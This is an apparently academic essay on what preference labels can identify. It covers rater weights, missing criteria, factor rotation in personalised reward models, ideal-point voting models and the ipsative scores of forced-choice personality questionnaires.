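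In the weighted-sum model, the rater prefers the first response with probability σ(w·δ), where δ is the vector of differences between the two responses' criterion levels and w is the vector of weights. Since σ always increases, the probability determines w·δ in units of the noise. Another weight vector w + u gives the same probability for every pair if and only if u·δ = 0 for every difference compared. A nonzero u with this property exists exactly when the differences don't span the space of criteria, so the weights are identified, up to the size of the noise, exactly when the differences do span it.

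The responses a = (2, 0), b = (0, 2) and c = (1, 1) fail this test because every difference among them is a multiple of (1, −1). A rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 chooses just like one with weights of 1.7 and 1.3. We can learn only from the labels that the weight on accuracy exceeds the weight on warmth by 0.4. Adding one pair that differs only in accuracy is enough to identify both weights.

Estimating curved value functions requires more varied pairs. If each level has its own value, a criterion with three levels has two unknowns once we fix its origin. Two such criteria have four unknowns, so the pairs must supply four independent differences. Further conditions apply when the shape of the noise is unknown. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (2025) studies models in which the analyst may have assumed the wrong shape. It requires that the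 criteria span the space and that one criterion with a nonzero weight can take any real value, whatever the levels of the others.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

Differences can span the space and still come close to failing. Suppose the differences in accuracy and in warmth both have variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ across the pairs. If most pairs are fairly close contests, N labels estimate each weight with a variance of about

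$$\frac{4}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the second factor is 1/0.19, so an analyst needs 5.3 times as many labels to estimate the weight as precisely as with uncorrelated criteria. At 0.99 the factor is 50. At exactly 1 the differences no longer span the space, and no number of labels is enough to estimate the weight.

The loss of precision affects only how the total weight divides between the two criteria. With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the sum of the two weights is about 0.06, while the standard error of their difference is about 0.28. Such data show clearly that raters like responses that are both accurate and warm, but give little evidence about which of the two qualities they care about.

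Dropping one criterion lowers the variance again but changes what the remaining weight means. Each extra point of accuracy comes with 0.9 points of warmth on average, so if we leave out warmth, the weight on accuracy also includes the effect of that warmth. It is better to collect labels on pairs where the criteria disagree, since ρ is a property of the pairs compared, not of all available responses.

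### One more response

When raters differ and their labels are anonymous, the labels show only what percentage of the population prefers each option in a pair. But if we know each option's level on every criterion, we can learn more from those percentages than we could for a, b and c.

Add a response d = (0, 0), which is neither accurate nor warm. Comparing a with d repeats the earlier test with a gap of two points in accuracy alone, which separated S from H but not from a population in which everyone has weights of about (0.4, 0.4). Comparing c with d rules that population out:

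| Comparison | Difference in (accuracy, warmth) | S | H | Everyone at (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a preferred to d | (2, 0) | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| b preferred to d | (0, 2) | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| c preferred to d | (1, 1) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 69.0% |

No single pair of weights can produce the column for S, because its first two rows require weights that add up to 0.8 and its third row requires weights that add up to 1. The labels therefore show that raters differ, even though nobody knows who gave which label.

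That conclusion depends on the noise being the same for every pair. Suppose everyone has weights of (0.5, 0.5), but lopsided responses are harder to judge, so the noise is 25 percent larger when raters compare a or b with d. This population also produces the column for S and splits evenly on every pair among a, b and c.

Even with equal noise, we cannot tell from these six pairs how raters differ. Suppose 66 percent of raters have weights of (0.5, 0.5), 17 percent have (1.5, −0.5) and 17 percent have (−0.5, 1.5). This population gives the same percentages as S on all six pairs, to one decimal place. We can distinguish it from S by comparing d with a response at (4, 0), which wins 74 percent of the time in S and 77 percent in the new population.

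### Recovering a whole distribution of weights

With a wide enough range of pairs, this process can identify the entire distribution. Suppose the first response in each pair is more accurate and the second is warmer, with a difference of k points in warmth for each point in accuracy. If the differences are very large, noise hardly matters, so the share of raters who choose the first response is the share who value a point of accuracy more than k points of warmth. By varying k, we can find how this rate of exchange is distributed in the population with only one label from each rater. In S, the share stays at 50 percent for every positive k, because half the raters would never trade accuracy for warmth and the other half always would. In H, it drops from 100 percent to zero as k passes 1.

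Economists call this a random-coefficient model. Hidehiko Ichimura and T. Scott Thompson gave conditions for identifying it in 1998, without assuming a shape for the distribution of weights. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, explained the result geometrically. They treat the noise in a judgment as one more random weight, attached to a criterion on which every pair differs by one point. Each rater's weights then form a vector, and only its direction can be identified because its length does not affect the choice. Each direction corresponds to a point on a globe. Each pair of responses cuts the globe in half through its centre, and the percentage who prefer the first response is the share of raters on one side of the cut.

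With only two weights, the globe becomes a circle. If we turn the cut slightly, some raters join the favourable side at one end of the cut and others leave it at the opposite end. The change in the percentage therefore gives the difference between the densities of raters in two opposite directions. If we know that all raters lie within one half of the circle, one of these densities is always zero, so the change gives us the other. The same holds on a globe of any dimension.

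### What the result assumes

Three assumptions carry this result, and each can fail with preference labels.

Raters' weights must be independent of the pairs they see. This can fail when people bring their own prompts. For example, those who ask medical questions may care more about accuracy and also see pairs that differ more in accuracy. Gautier and Kitamura show that an instrument can help. An instrument here is a variable that shifts the criterion levels but is unrelated to the raters' weights and to the other influences on those levels.

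All raters must also lie within one half of the globe. This holds if everyone gives accuracy a positive weight, and in S because each rater's two weights add up to a positive number. Without this assumption, we couldn't distinguish one balanced set of raters with opposite tastes from another, as with the weight vectors β and −β earlier. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) confirms that the distribution is then not identified even with an unlimited range of criteria, though its mean is. The percentages can contradict the assumption, so they partially test it.

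The hardest assumption to meet is that the differences between responses cover every direction and every size. Gautier and Kitamura point out that this excludes criteria with discrete or bounded levels, and ratings from 1 to 5 are both discrete and bounded. Small differences reveal little beyond the average weights. For example, a response that is a tenth of a point more accurate wins 51.2 percent of the time in both S and H.

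Stronger assumptions about the raters can compensate for a limited range. Gautier and Kitamura let the criteria with limited range have the same weight for everyone, provided that some criterion with unlimited range also does. *Identification and estimation of multinomial choice models with latent special covariates* (2018) shows that if one random weight follows a normal distribution, bounded criteria can be enough to identify the distribution of the random intercept, the part of utility that does not depend on the measured criteria. In both cases, the result depends partly on the analyst's assumptions about how raters differ.

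The distribution is also slow to estimate, because very different distributions can produce nearly the same percentages. If the density of raters has s derivatives and there are K criteria, the error of Gautier and Kitamura's estimator shrinks at best in proportion to

$$N^{-s/(2s+2K+1)}.$$

Halving the error of an ordinary percentage estimate takes four times as many labels. Here, with s = 2, it takes about 23 times as many for two criteria and about 180 times as many for five. Even this rate holds only if extreme differences are so common that their variance is infinite. The estimator can still pick out coarse features. In one simulation with 500 choices, it located both peaks of a population made up of two groups.

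### Two people whose answers lose their names

Richer answers can replace some of these assumptions. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) considers two people who both answer every question without noise, but whose answers arrive unlabelled. Each answer is a matching value, as in a standard sequence. For example, the two people might be asked what price would make a car with a range of 400 km as attractive as a €30,000 car with a range of 200 km. The answers might be €34,000 and €43,000, with no record of who gave which.

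Each new question could double the number of ways to assign answers to people, so twenty questions would allow about a million. Auriau and colleagues avoid this by asking questions whose answers fit only one assignment. They assume each value function is made of straight segments and that the points where the slope can change are known.

Suppose we measure each person's values in units of one point of accuracy, and we know that below a warmth of 5, a point of warmth is worth 2 to the first person and 5 to the second. Questions about warmth above 5 show that the slopes there are 1 and 3, but not which person has which. We can find out with a single question about how much extra warmth, starting from 4.5, would make up for losing 4 points of accuracy. The first half-point is worth 1 to the first person and 2.5 to the second. If the first person has the slope of 1 above 5, the two answers are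 3.5 and 1. If the first person has the slope of 3, the answers are 1.5 and 2.

Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions always identifies both people's value functions. But each matching answer gives a number, which is more information than the direction given by a pairwise label. The same two people also answer every question, so the data are repeated anonymous answers rather than single labels from different people. The proof does not cover noisy answers, and the case of more than two people remains open.

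### Weights on known rewards

The same reasoning applies when the "criteria" are the interests of different people. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models teams that must agree on one of several options, each of which gives every member a known reward. The team's utility for an option is the sum of the members' rewards, each weighted by that member's negotiation strength. The model estimates these strengths from choices over many items. The table shows the rewards in one real item and the probabilities the model gives for the illustrative strengths in brackets.

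| Member | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.6) | 0 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 (1.2) | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 (0.8) | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 (0.4) | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Probability of team choice | 6% | 20% | 44% | 13% | 16% |

The spanning condition shows that this item alone provides information about only two differences among the model's four weights. The rewards of members 1 and 4 always add up to 100, as do those of members 2 and 3, so the team's choice depends only on how much stronger member 1 is than member 4, and member 2 than member 3.

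Teammates and positions can change from item to item, which provides other comparisons. But if every option in an item had the same total reward, as they do here, adding a constant to everyone's strength would never change a choice. Only the model's assumption that the log strengths are normally distributed around zero would then determine that constant. Zhang and colleagues report that the model recovered the strengths satisfactorily in simulations and made predictions well above chance on data from simulated negotiation tasks.

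The model also allows a member, with some probability, to ignore the team's choice and answer according to their own rewards, so the analyst never observes the team's choice directly. Even when the rewards are known, the estimated strengths depend on correctly modeling how people arrive at their answers.

### When a criterion is missing

Everything so far assumes that the analyst has measured every criterion that matters. Suppose raters also care about length, with weight g, and nobody has recorded it. Across the compared pairs, let each extra point on measured criterion k come with $\lambda_k$ extra points of length on average, and let the rest of the length difference be a normal variable with standard deviation τ, unrelated to the measured criteria. If the noise in a comparison is normal with standard deviation 1, the fitted weight on criterion k approaches

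$$\frac{w_k + g\lambda_k}{\sqrt{1 + g^2\tau^2}}.$$

The numerator includes the effect of the length that accompanies criterion k. The denominator appears because the unexplained part of length acts as extra noise. The denominator shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratios.

For example, suppose accuracy, warmth and length each have a weight of 0.5 and τ is 1. Each extra point of accuracy brings 0.8 points of length, and warmth is unrelated to length. A model that omits length then gives fitted weights of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.45 for warmth. Accuracy seems to count 1.8 times as much as warmth, although raters value the two equally. If raters instead dislike length, with a weight of −0.5, the fitted weight on accuracy falls to 0.09. If they dislike length this much and each point of accuracy brings 1.2 points of length, the fitted weight on accuracy is negative,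 so raters seem to dislike accuracy even though they value it.

Collecting more labels does not correct this bias. Given only the measured differences, raters who care about length produce the same percentages as raters who ignore length and have the fitted weights. But the two explanations imply different results if someone makes responses more accurate without making them longer. One can avoid the bias by comparing responses of equal length or by varying accuracy independently of length. Random edits work only if they leave the other criteria unchanged. An instruction to write more warmly, for example, may well make responses longer too.

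Many labels on the same pairs can at least reveal that the model is missing a criterion. Take two pairs that are equal in accuracy and warmth, with the first response one point longer in one pair and one point shorter in the other. The fitted model, which omits length, predicts an even split for both, but raters prefer the first response 69 percent of the time in one pair and 31 percent in the other. An analyst can't tell from this gap which criterion is missing, and errors in the measured levels could also produce it. With repeated labels, an analyst can also treat the missing criterion as a latent factor and estimate it from the choices that tend to occur together.

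## When the criteria are hidden: factors recovered from many raters

Most preference datasets don't include measured criterion levels. An analyst who has only repeated labels must infer both the levels and the weights from which choices tend to go together. Psychologists call such hidden quantities *factors* and have worked with them since Charles Spearman's 1904 study of intelligence. The analyst can learn from repeated labels how many factors there are and how a rater who has given enough labels will choose next, but not whether a factor is a criterion that anyone has in mind.

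### Two matrices with the same product

Suppose each rater has labelled each pair so many times that we know all of that rater's utility differences. Leaving noise aside, put the utilities in a table U with a row for each rater and a column for each response. Under the weighted-sum model,

$$U = WX,$$

where each row of W holds one rater's weights and each column of X holds one response's levels. With K criteria, let R be any K × K matrix that has an inverse. Then

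$$WX = (WR^{-1})(RX).$$

The matrix RX contains new levels and WR⁻¹ contains new weights, but their product, WR⁻¹RX, is still WX. Every utility and the probability of every possible set of labels therefore stay the same.

For example, we can replace accuracy and warmth with their sum and their difference (accuracy minus warmth). For the four responses and the two groups of raters in population S, this gives:

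| | Accuracy, warmth | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of a | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Levels of b | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Levels of c | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Levels of d | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weights of an accuracy rater | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Weights of a warmth rater | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

An accuracy rater's utility for a is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 in the left-hand column and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 in the right-hand one. All the other utilities match too.

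The two columns describe the raters differently. In the left column, there are two camps, and neither cares at all about what the other values. In the right column, everyone cares equally about the total amount of accuracy and warmth, and the camps disagree only about whether a response should lean toward accuracy or warmth. Collecting more labels cannot show which description is correct.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for personalised reward models in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They warn that a common check, whether a learned factor aligns with a named concept such as helpfulness, means nothing until something else has fixed the axes. Otherwise, a suitable R can give the factor any degree of alignment with the concept without changing any predictions.

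### What is lost and what survives

The matrix R contains K² free numbers, so a model with eight factors has 64 numbers that the labels do not determine. Some changes affect only one factor. We can change its unit, as we could for measured criteria, or reverse the signs of both its levels and its weights, which turns warmth into coldness and a liking for warmth into a dislike of coldness.

Other changes mix the factors. An analyst can rule out many of these by requiring the raters' weights to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, but the axes can still rotate through K(K−1)/2 angles, which is one angle for two factors and 28 for eight. For example, the axes for sum and difference are rotated 45 degrees from those for accuracy and warmth. Whichever axes the analyst chooses, the labels don't show what to call them.

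The number of independent factors can still be recovered, because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change it. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so we can subtract each rater's average utility from their row, which discards how much the rater likes the responses overall. The n entries in each row then add up to zero, so at most n − 1 of them can vary independently. Comparisons among ten responses can therefore identify at most nine factors, however many criteria the raters use.

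The number of dimensions can differ from the number of criteria. Raters in population H all weigh two criteria in the same way, so their table has only one dimension. The table for population S also has only one dimension if it covers just responses a, b and c, because those responses trade accuracy for warmth one to one. Adding d produces a second dimension.

Predictions also do not depend on R. Once we know a rater's weights on the factors, we can predict that rater's choice between any two responses whose factor levels we know. To estimate a new rater's weights, we need labels on pairs whose differences span the space of factors, just as when the criteria are known. A personalised reward model can therefore work well even if nobody knows what its factors mean.

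### Ways of fixing the axes

The most direct way to recover the original criteria is to include pairs that differ on only one of them. Since a and d differ by two points of accuracy and nothing else, each rater's lead for a over d is twice that rater's weight on accuracy. One such pair for each criterion gives all the weights. The weights then give the levels of the other responses, provided that raters differ in enough ways. In population H they don't, so a response with a utility of 1 could have any mixture of accuracy and warmth that adds up to 2. The method also assumes that someone can tell that a pair's responses are otherwise equal, which can't be confirmed from the labels.

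Another way is to assume that many of the numbers are zero. This is common in item response theory, the standard family of models for answers to test questions. A person's hidden traits correspond to a rater's weights, and a question's factor loadings correspond to the difference in levels between two responses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, explain that test designers often know which traits each question measures. They record this in a table of ones and zeros called a Q-matrix, and set a loading to zero wherever the table has a zero. In one example with five questions and two traits, the first three questions measure one trait and the last three measure the other, so only the middle question measures both. Rotating the axes would change the zeros, so a well-designed Q-matrix rules rotation out.

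Without a Q-matrix, analysts usually assume that most loadings are zero and look for the rotation that comes closest to this, which can lead to the wrong axes. Each of the six pairs among a, b, c and d has two differences in level, one on each axis, for twelve in total. If the axes are accuracy and warmth, two of the twelve are zero, because a and d are equally warm and b and d are equally accurate. If the axes are the sum and difference of accuracy and warmth, four are zero. A search for sparse loadings would therefore select the sum and difference, even if the raters were thinking about accuracy and warmth. The sparsity assumption suits tests with questions written to measure one thing each, but it is harder to defend for ordinary pairs of responses, which can differ in many ways at once.

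Fixing the signs of the factors achieves less, because the axes can still rotate. For example, knowing that one response is warmer than another only lets us tell a warmth factor from a coldness factor. A stronger constraint is that each rater's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. This assumes that no rater dislikes any of the criteria, which is doubtful for a criterion like length.

Even this rule does not determine the axes. Suppose raters' weights on accuracy range from 0.3 to 0.7. We could replace the two criteria with two blends, one of 80 percent accuracy and 20 percent warmth and the other with the proportions reversed. A rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the criteria then has weights of 0.83 and 0.17 on the blends, which also obey the rule. If some raters care only about accuracy and others only about warmth, their weights on these blends would break the rule, but their weights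 on factors that lie further apart, such as 1.2 times accuracy minus 0.2 times warmth, would not. Eldagla and colleagues write that dropping the rule loses identifiability, but to secure it an analyst who keeps the rule must also assume that each criterion has raters who care about nothing else and that the factors lie no further apart than the raters' weights require.

### Vectors and ideal points

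Psychologists built factor models of choice long before reward models existed. In Yoshio Takane's 1989 model, which Cattelan describes, each option has a loading on each of a few factors, and these loadings determine the covariances between utilities. With ten options and two factors, the model has 17 free parameters in place of the 45 variances and covariances of utility differences. Only differences between options matter here, as with the covariance classes described earlier.

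Takane's framework also covers the *wandering vector model*, which treats each option as a point in space and each rater as a direction drawn at random from a normal distribution. The rater prefers whichever option lies further in that direction. This is the weighted-sum model with normally distributed weights. Cattelan considers such models powerful because the data alone determine the number of dimensions.

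In a vector model, a rater who likes warmth always wants more of it. An *ideal-point model* instead gives each rater a preferred spot, and the rater chooses the closer option. Someone whose ideal warmth is 4 would rank responses with warmth 5, 2 and 8 in that order, because they lie 1, 2 and 4 points away. If u is the rater's ideal point and utility falls with squared distance, the lead of y over z is

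$$\|z-u\|^2-\|y-u\|^2 = 2u\cdot(y-z) - \big(\|y\|^2-\|z\|^2\big).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original criteria and one extra criterion, the squared distance from zero. The weight on each original criterion is twice the rater's ideal level for it, and every rater gives the extra criterion a weight of −1. The rater in the example gives warmth a weight of 8 and its square a weight of −1.

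An ideal-point model with one hidden factor is therefore a special case of a vector model with two, so the number of dimensions an analyst finds depends on which kind of model they fit. The analyst can test the special case against the labels, because it requires all raters to give the squared factor the same weight and the items' levels on the two factors to lie on a parabola.

Political scientists use ideal-point models to place legislators on a line from left to right. In the model that Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, start from, legislator i has position $\theta_i$ and votes for bill j with probability

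$$\Phi(\alpha_j + \beta_j\theta_i),$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the noise and on where the bill's passage and its defeat lie on the line. Joseph Bafumi and colleagues distinguished three kinds of aliasing in such models in 2005, meaning three ways to change the numbers without changing any vote:

- *Additive aliasing* moves every legislator by the same distance, and each $\alpha_j$ changes to compensate.
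- *Multiplicative aliasing* stretches the line and shrinks each $\beta_j$ in proportion.
- *Reflection* swaps left and right by reversing the sign of every $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$.

Setting the average position to 0 and the variance to 1 removes the additive and multiplicative ambiguities. Analysts can resolve the reflection ambiguity with outside knowledge, for example by requiring the most conservative legislators to have positive positions. With more than one dimension, the axes can also rotate.

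Positions on an axis with a fixed sign and unit can still mislead. Standard methods rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat, as more conservative than 69 percent of Democrats in the 2019–20 House of Representatives. Seo and colleagues attribute this to protest votes, in which progressives voted alongside conservative Republicans against their own party's bills. They add a separate shift for each vote, assume that nearly all the shifts are zero, and find that Ocasio-Cortez is then firmly on the progressive wing. Preference labels have the same weakness, since one rater who finds a response too warm and another who finds it not warm enough may both reject it.

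Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study an intermediate case. The analyst knows d features of each option, but not how much each feature matters or how the features interact. All raters share one measure of distance, which depends on a symmetric d × d matrix, and each rater has a separate ideal point. The matrix has D = d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, and each of m raters adds d more unknowns. Canal and colleagues prove that identification requires

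- at least D + dm comparisons in total,
- at least d comparisons from each rater, and
- at least D + d + 1 options.

They also construct a sufficient set of comparisons that uses the minimum number of comparisons and options. With five features, a single rater would have to make 20 comparisons. A hundred raters who share the distance measure would have to make 515 in total, or about five each. Both cases require at least 21 options.

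These counts assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two squared distances, which is far more information than a pairwise label provides. For noisy labels, Canal and colleagues prove recovery only under further assumptions about how raters respond. Recovery can fail even with exact answers. If every option is equally far from every rater's ideal point, all the differences are zero and nothing can be learned from them. And if a feature has no effect on distance, no comparison can show what level of it a rater would like. But the axes cannot rotate here, because the analyst knows the features.

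### Reward models with a few shared factors

Personalised reward models use the same product of weights and levels. A pretrained language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and a trained layer converts the embedding into levels on a few factors that all raters share. For a new rater, developers keep the factors fixed and estimate only that rater's weights.

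Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, choose the number of factors, from 2 to 50, by testing which predicts held-out labels best. They require each rater's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1. They compare their method with an ordinary scalar reward model and with *PAL* (2024), an ideal-point method in which each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. The table shows the percentage of new raters' choices that each method predicted correctly.

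| Data | Labels per new rater | Scalar | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Simulated raters with similar tastes | 9 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training rater | 50 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training rater | 50 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

The simulated raters are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, so they fit LoRe's assumptions by construction. The Reddit data come from 40 real annotators, 20 of whom supplied the training labels. On the Reddit data, LoRe led the scalar model by 6.2 points when each training rater gave 100 labels and by 2.4 points when each gave 150.

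Bose and colleagues also reported 71 percent accuracy for new raters on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, using about four labels from each new rater. The scalar model scored 61 percent. But Eldagla and colleagues found a mistake in the code released with LoRe. The code put each rejected response in list brackets and quotation marks and left the preferred one as plain text, so a model could pick the preferred response from the punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their tests fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model. Their correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected the published accuracies, so the PRISM result is not evidence that personalisation works.

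Eldagla and colleagues built their own version, which splits each rater's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. They fitted it to 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 labels per person. Its accuracy on held-out choices was 3 points higher than the pretrained reward model's with any number of factors from 1 to 20. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from the shared part. For 60 new raters, the shared weights alone predicted 66.6 percent of choices correctly. Adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy to 65.4 percent with 5 labels per rater and 66.1 percent with 50.

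A weak method could produce the same result, so they also tested whether theirs could find differences they had planted. Among simulated raters with conflicting tastes, a single shared set of weights predicted 52 percent of choices and personal weights predicted 91 percent. When they planted two opposed tastes in the PRISM data, with 15 labels per rater, personal weights raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. The method would therefore probably have found strong differences of this kind in the real data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones the embedding represents poorly. Even among simulated raters, it matched only about half to their own tastes rather than to someone else's.

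Barreto and colleagues also report their clearest gains with simulated raters. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each rater either like or dislike each feature. They trained their model only on the raters' labels for about 61,000 pairs. With 32 learned features and 10 labels from each new rater, it predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly. Two large language models given the same 10 labels as examples did no better than chance. When features were learned without rater IDs, weighting them separately for each rater predicted choices no better than using a single score for everyone.

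Recovering the factors takes repeated labels from each rater, although the same paper contains a result that seems to favour anonymous labels. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new raters is smallest when each rater gives just one. The bound applies only to that gap, so it doesn't show that the factors can be recovered from single labels.

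### Criteria or only a basis

A *basis* is any set of factors whose weighted sums reproduce all the raters' utilities. High accuracy shows that a model has found a good basis, but R can turn that basis into infinitely many other good ones. The model of Barreto and colleagues therefore gives no reason to read its learned features as criteria. In their simulation, the raters have only 13 criteria, so the 32 learned features cannot correspond to them one to one.

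LoRe's factors are also only a basis, because its restriction on the weights does not fix the axes. The prototypes in *PAL* are closer to types of rater than to criteria. *PAL* measures distances in a learned space, and rotating the space does not change the distances, so its axes have no fixed meaning either.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain a definite set of axes without rater IDs. For each of 550,000 pairs, they take the difference z between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. They then find the directions along which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. An embedding of 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 directions, and each serves as a separate reward model, though its sign remains arbitrary.

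These axes depend mainly on the responses rather than on which one raters chose. The calculation uses the products zzᵀ, and swapping the winner and loser of a pair turns z into −z, which leaves the product unchanged. Except for the effect of subtracting the average difference, the method would find the same axes if the winners were chosen at random. Rotation is no longer a problem because the spread of the embeddings determines the axes, but that spread need not match the criteria that raters use.

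Some of the directions predict particular qualities. Luo and colleagues tested the 100 directions with the largest spread on sets of pairs, with each set concerning one quality. When the embeddings came from the smaller of two reward models, direction 9 was right 96 percent of the time on humour, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary reward model on the same embeddings. Picking the best of 100 directions after seeing the scores inflates the result, but not enough to explain 96 percent, since the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64 percent on 80 pairs. However, direction 9 was also joint best on user-friendliness, with 80 percent, so it doesn't measure humour alone. With the larger reward model, other directions scored best on both qualities.

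*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that earlier models with hidden components "leave open what the components represent", and that overall labels give no explicit signal about how to organise them. It uses sparsity and diversity among the components to make them easier to interpret. This is the same strategy as searching for sparse loadings, and it also assumes that the real criteria are sparse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) models each rater's preferences probabilistically. Probabilities can represent the uncertainty about a rater's weights when there are only a few labels, but they do not fix the axes unless the assumed distribution favours particular ones.

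Eldagla and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by reporting only quantities that R cannot change, such as the direction in the embedding space along which the population's reward rises. But even that direction is hard to interpret. They randomly split 941 raters into two halves and estimated the direction separately in each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Yet the two directions' scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did (67.0 percent correct against 67.2). An embedding has thousands of dimensions, and two directions can differ a great deal along those in which the compared responses hardly vary, without changing their scores much. Someone inferring the raters' criteria from these directions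 could therefore reach different conclusions from the two halves, even though both rank responses in nearly the same way.

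## Ipsative scores: what forced-choice questionnaires lose

Personality questionnaires avoid the problem of rotating axes because each statement is written to measure a known trait. But many of them lose a person's overall level across the traits.

A *forced-choice questionnaire* presents statements in blocks and asks respondents which statement in each block describes them best. A block might contain "I check my work twice", "I stay calm under pressure", "I see the best in people" and "I enjoy unfamiliar ideas", which measure conscientiousness, emotional stability, agreeableness and openness. The statements are the options and, as with test questions, the respondent's trait levels act as weights and each statement's factor loading acts as its criterion level.

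Psychologists adopted the forced-choice format because ratings are easy to distort. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, list the usual biases: some people agree with almost any statement, some avoid the ends of the scale, and managers who think well of an employee tend to rate everything about that employee highly. A general tendency to agree, like a rater's general generosity, adds equally to every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

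Employers also hope the format makes faking harder. An applicant can agree with every flattering statement on a rating scale, but has to choose between equally flattering statements in a forced-choice block. *How Item Response Theory can solve problems of ipsative data* (Brown, 2010) reports that people told to fake a good impression can raise their scores by as much as one standard deviation on rating questionnaires, but only by about a third of one on forced-choice questionnaires. Other experiments found no such advantage, and *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice* (Brown) describes the evidence as inconclusive. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, and found an average inflation of 0.06, a very small effect.

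### Scoring by counting choices

Respondents mark one statement in each block of four as most like them and one as least like them. In classical scoring, each statement adds points to the scale for its trait: two if marked "most", one if unmarked, and none if marked "least".

Every block therefore adds four points to the respondent's total, whatever the respondent chooses. *The Occupational Personality Questionnaire Revolution* (Brown and Bartram, 2009) describes the forced-choice version of that questionnaire, which had 104 such blocks and 32 scales. Under this rule, everyone who completes it gets 416 points, an average of 13 per scale. A respondent can gain points on one scale only by losing them on another.

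Raymond Cattell called scores of this kind *ipsative* in 1944, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself", because they compare a person's traits with one another. A *normative score* also allows comparison with other people.

### Two people with the same scores

Suppose Ruth is above average on four traits and Carl is below average on all four. The table gives their levels in standard deviations from the average. They answer ten blocks, each with one statement per trait, and the utility of each statement equals the respondent's level on the trait it measures.

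| | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's level | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Carl's level | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Ruth's score | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carl's score | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In every block, Carl and Ruth both choose the conscientious statement as most like them and the open one as least like them. They get identical scores, although Carl is less conscientious than Ruth is open.

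Ruth is 2.5 standard deviations above Carl on every trait, so each statement's utility is 2.5 higher for her, and the differences between statements are the same for both. They are therefore observationally equivalent, even if their answers are noisy or the statements differ in general appeal. Being high on every trait has no effect on Ruth's choices, and neither would a habit of agreeing with everything, so the format removes the real difference along with the bias.

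Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned in the 1931 manual for their *Study of Values* that the strongest value of a generally apathetic person may be weaker than the weakest value of someone who cares deeply about everything.

Ipsative scores can reverse the order of two people on an attribute. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, invents ten students with scores on four attributes, then shifts each student's scores so that they add to 100. One student is 0.8 standard deviations above average on a qualifying examination and another is average. After the shift, the first has 23.5 points for the examination and the second has 29.2, because the first did even better on two other attributes and the second did worse on them. All ten students have the same original score on one attribute, yet after the shift that attribute varies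 more than any other.

### What a constant total does to correlations

The constant total also distorts the statistics that psychologists use to check a test. Write $S_k$ for a person's score on trait k, K for the number of traits, and C for the total, which is the same for everyone. A constant has no covariance with anything, so for any trait j

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{Cov}(S_j,S_k)=\operatorname{Cov}\Big(S_j,\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k\Big)=\operatorname{Cov}(S_j,C)=0.$$

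Each row of the covariance matrix therefore adds up to zero. One entry in the row is the variance of $S_j$, which is positive, so the other K − 1 entries must add up to minus that variance. If all the scores have the same variance, the average correlation between two traits is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

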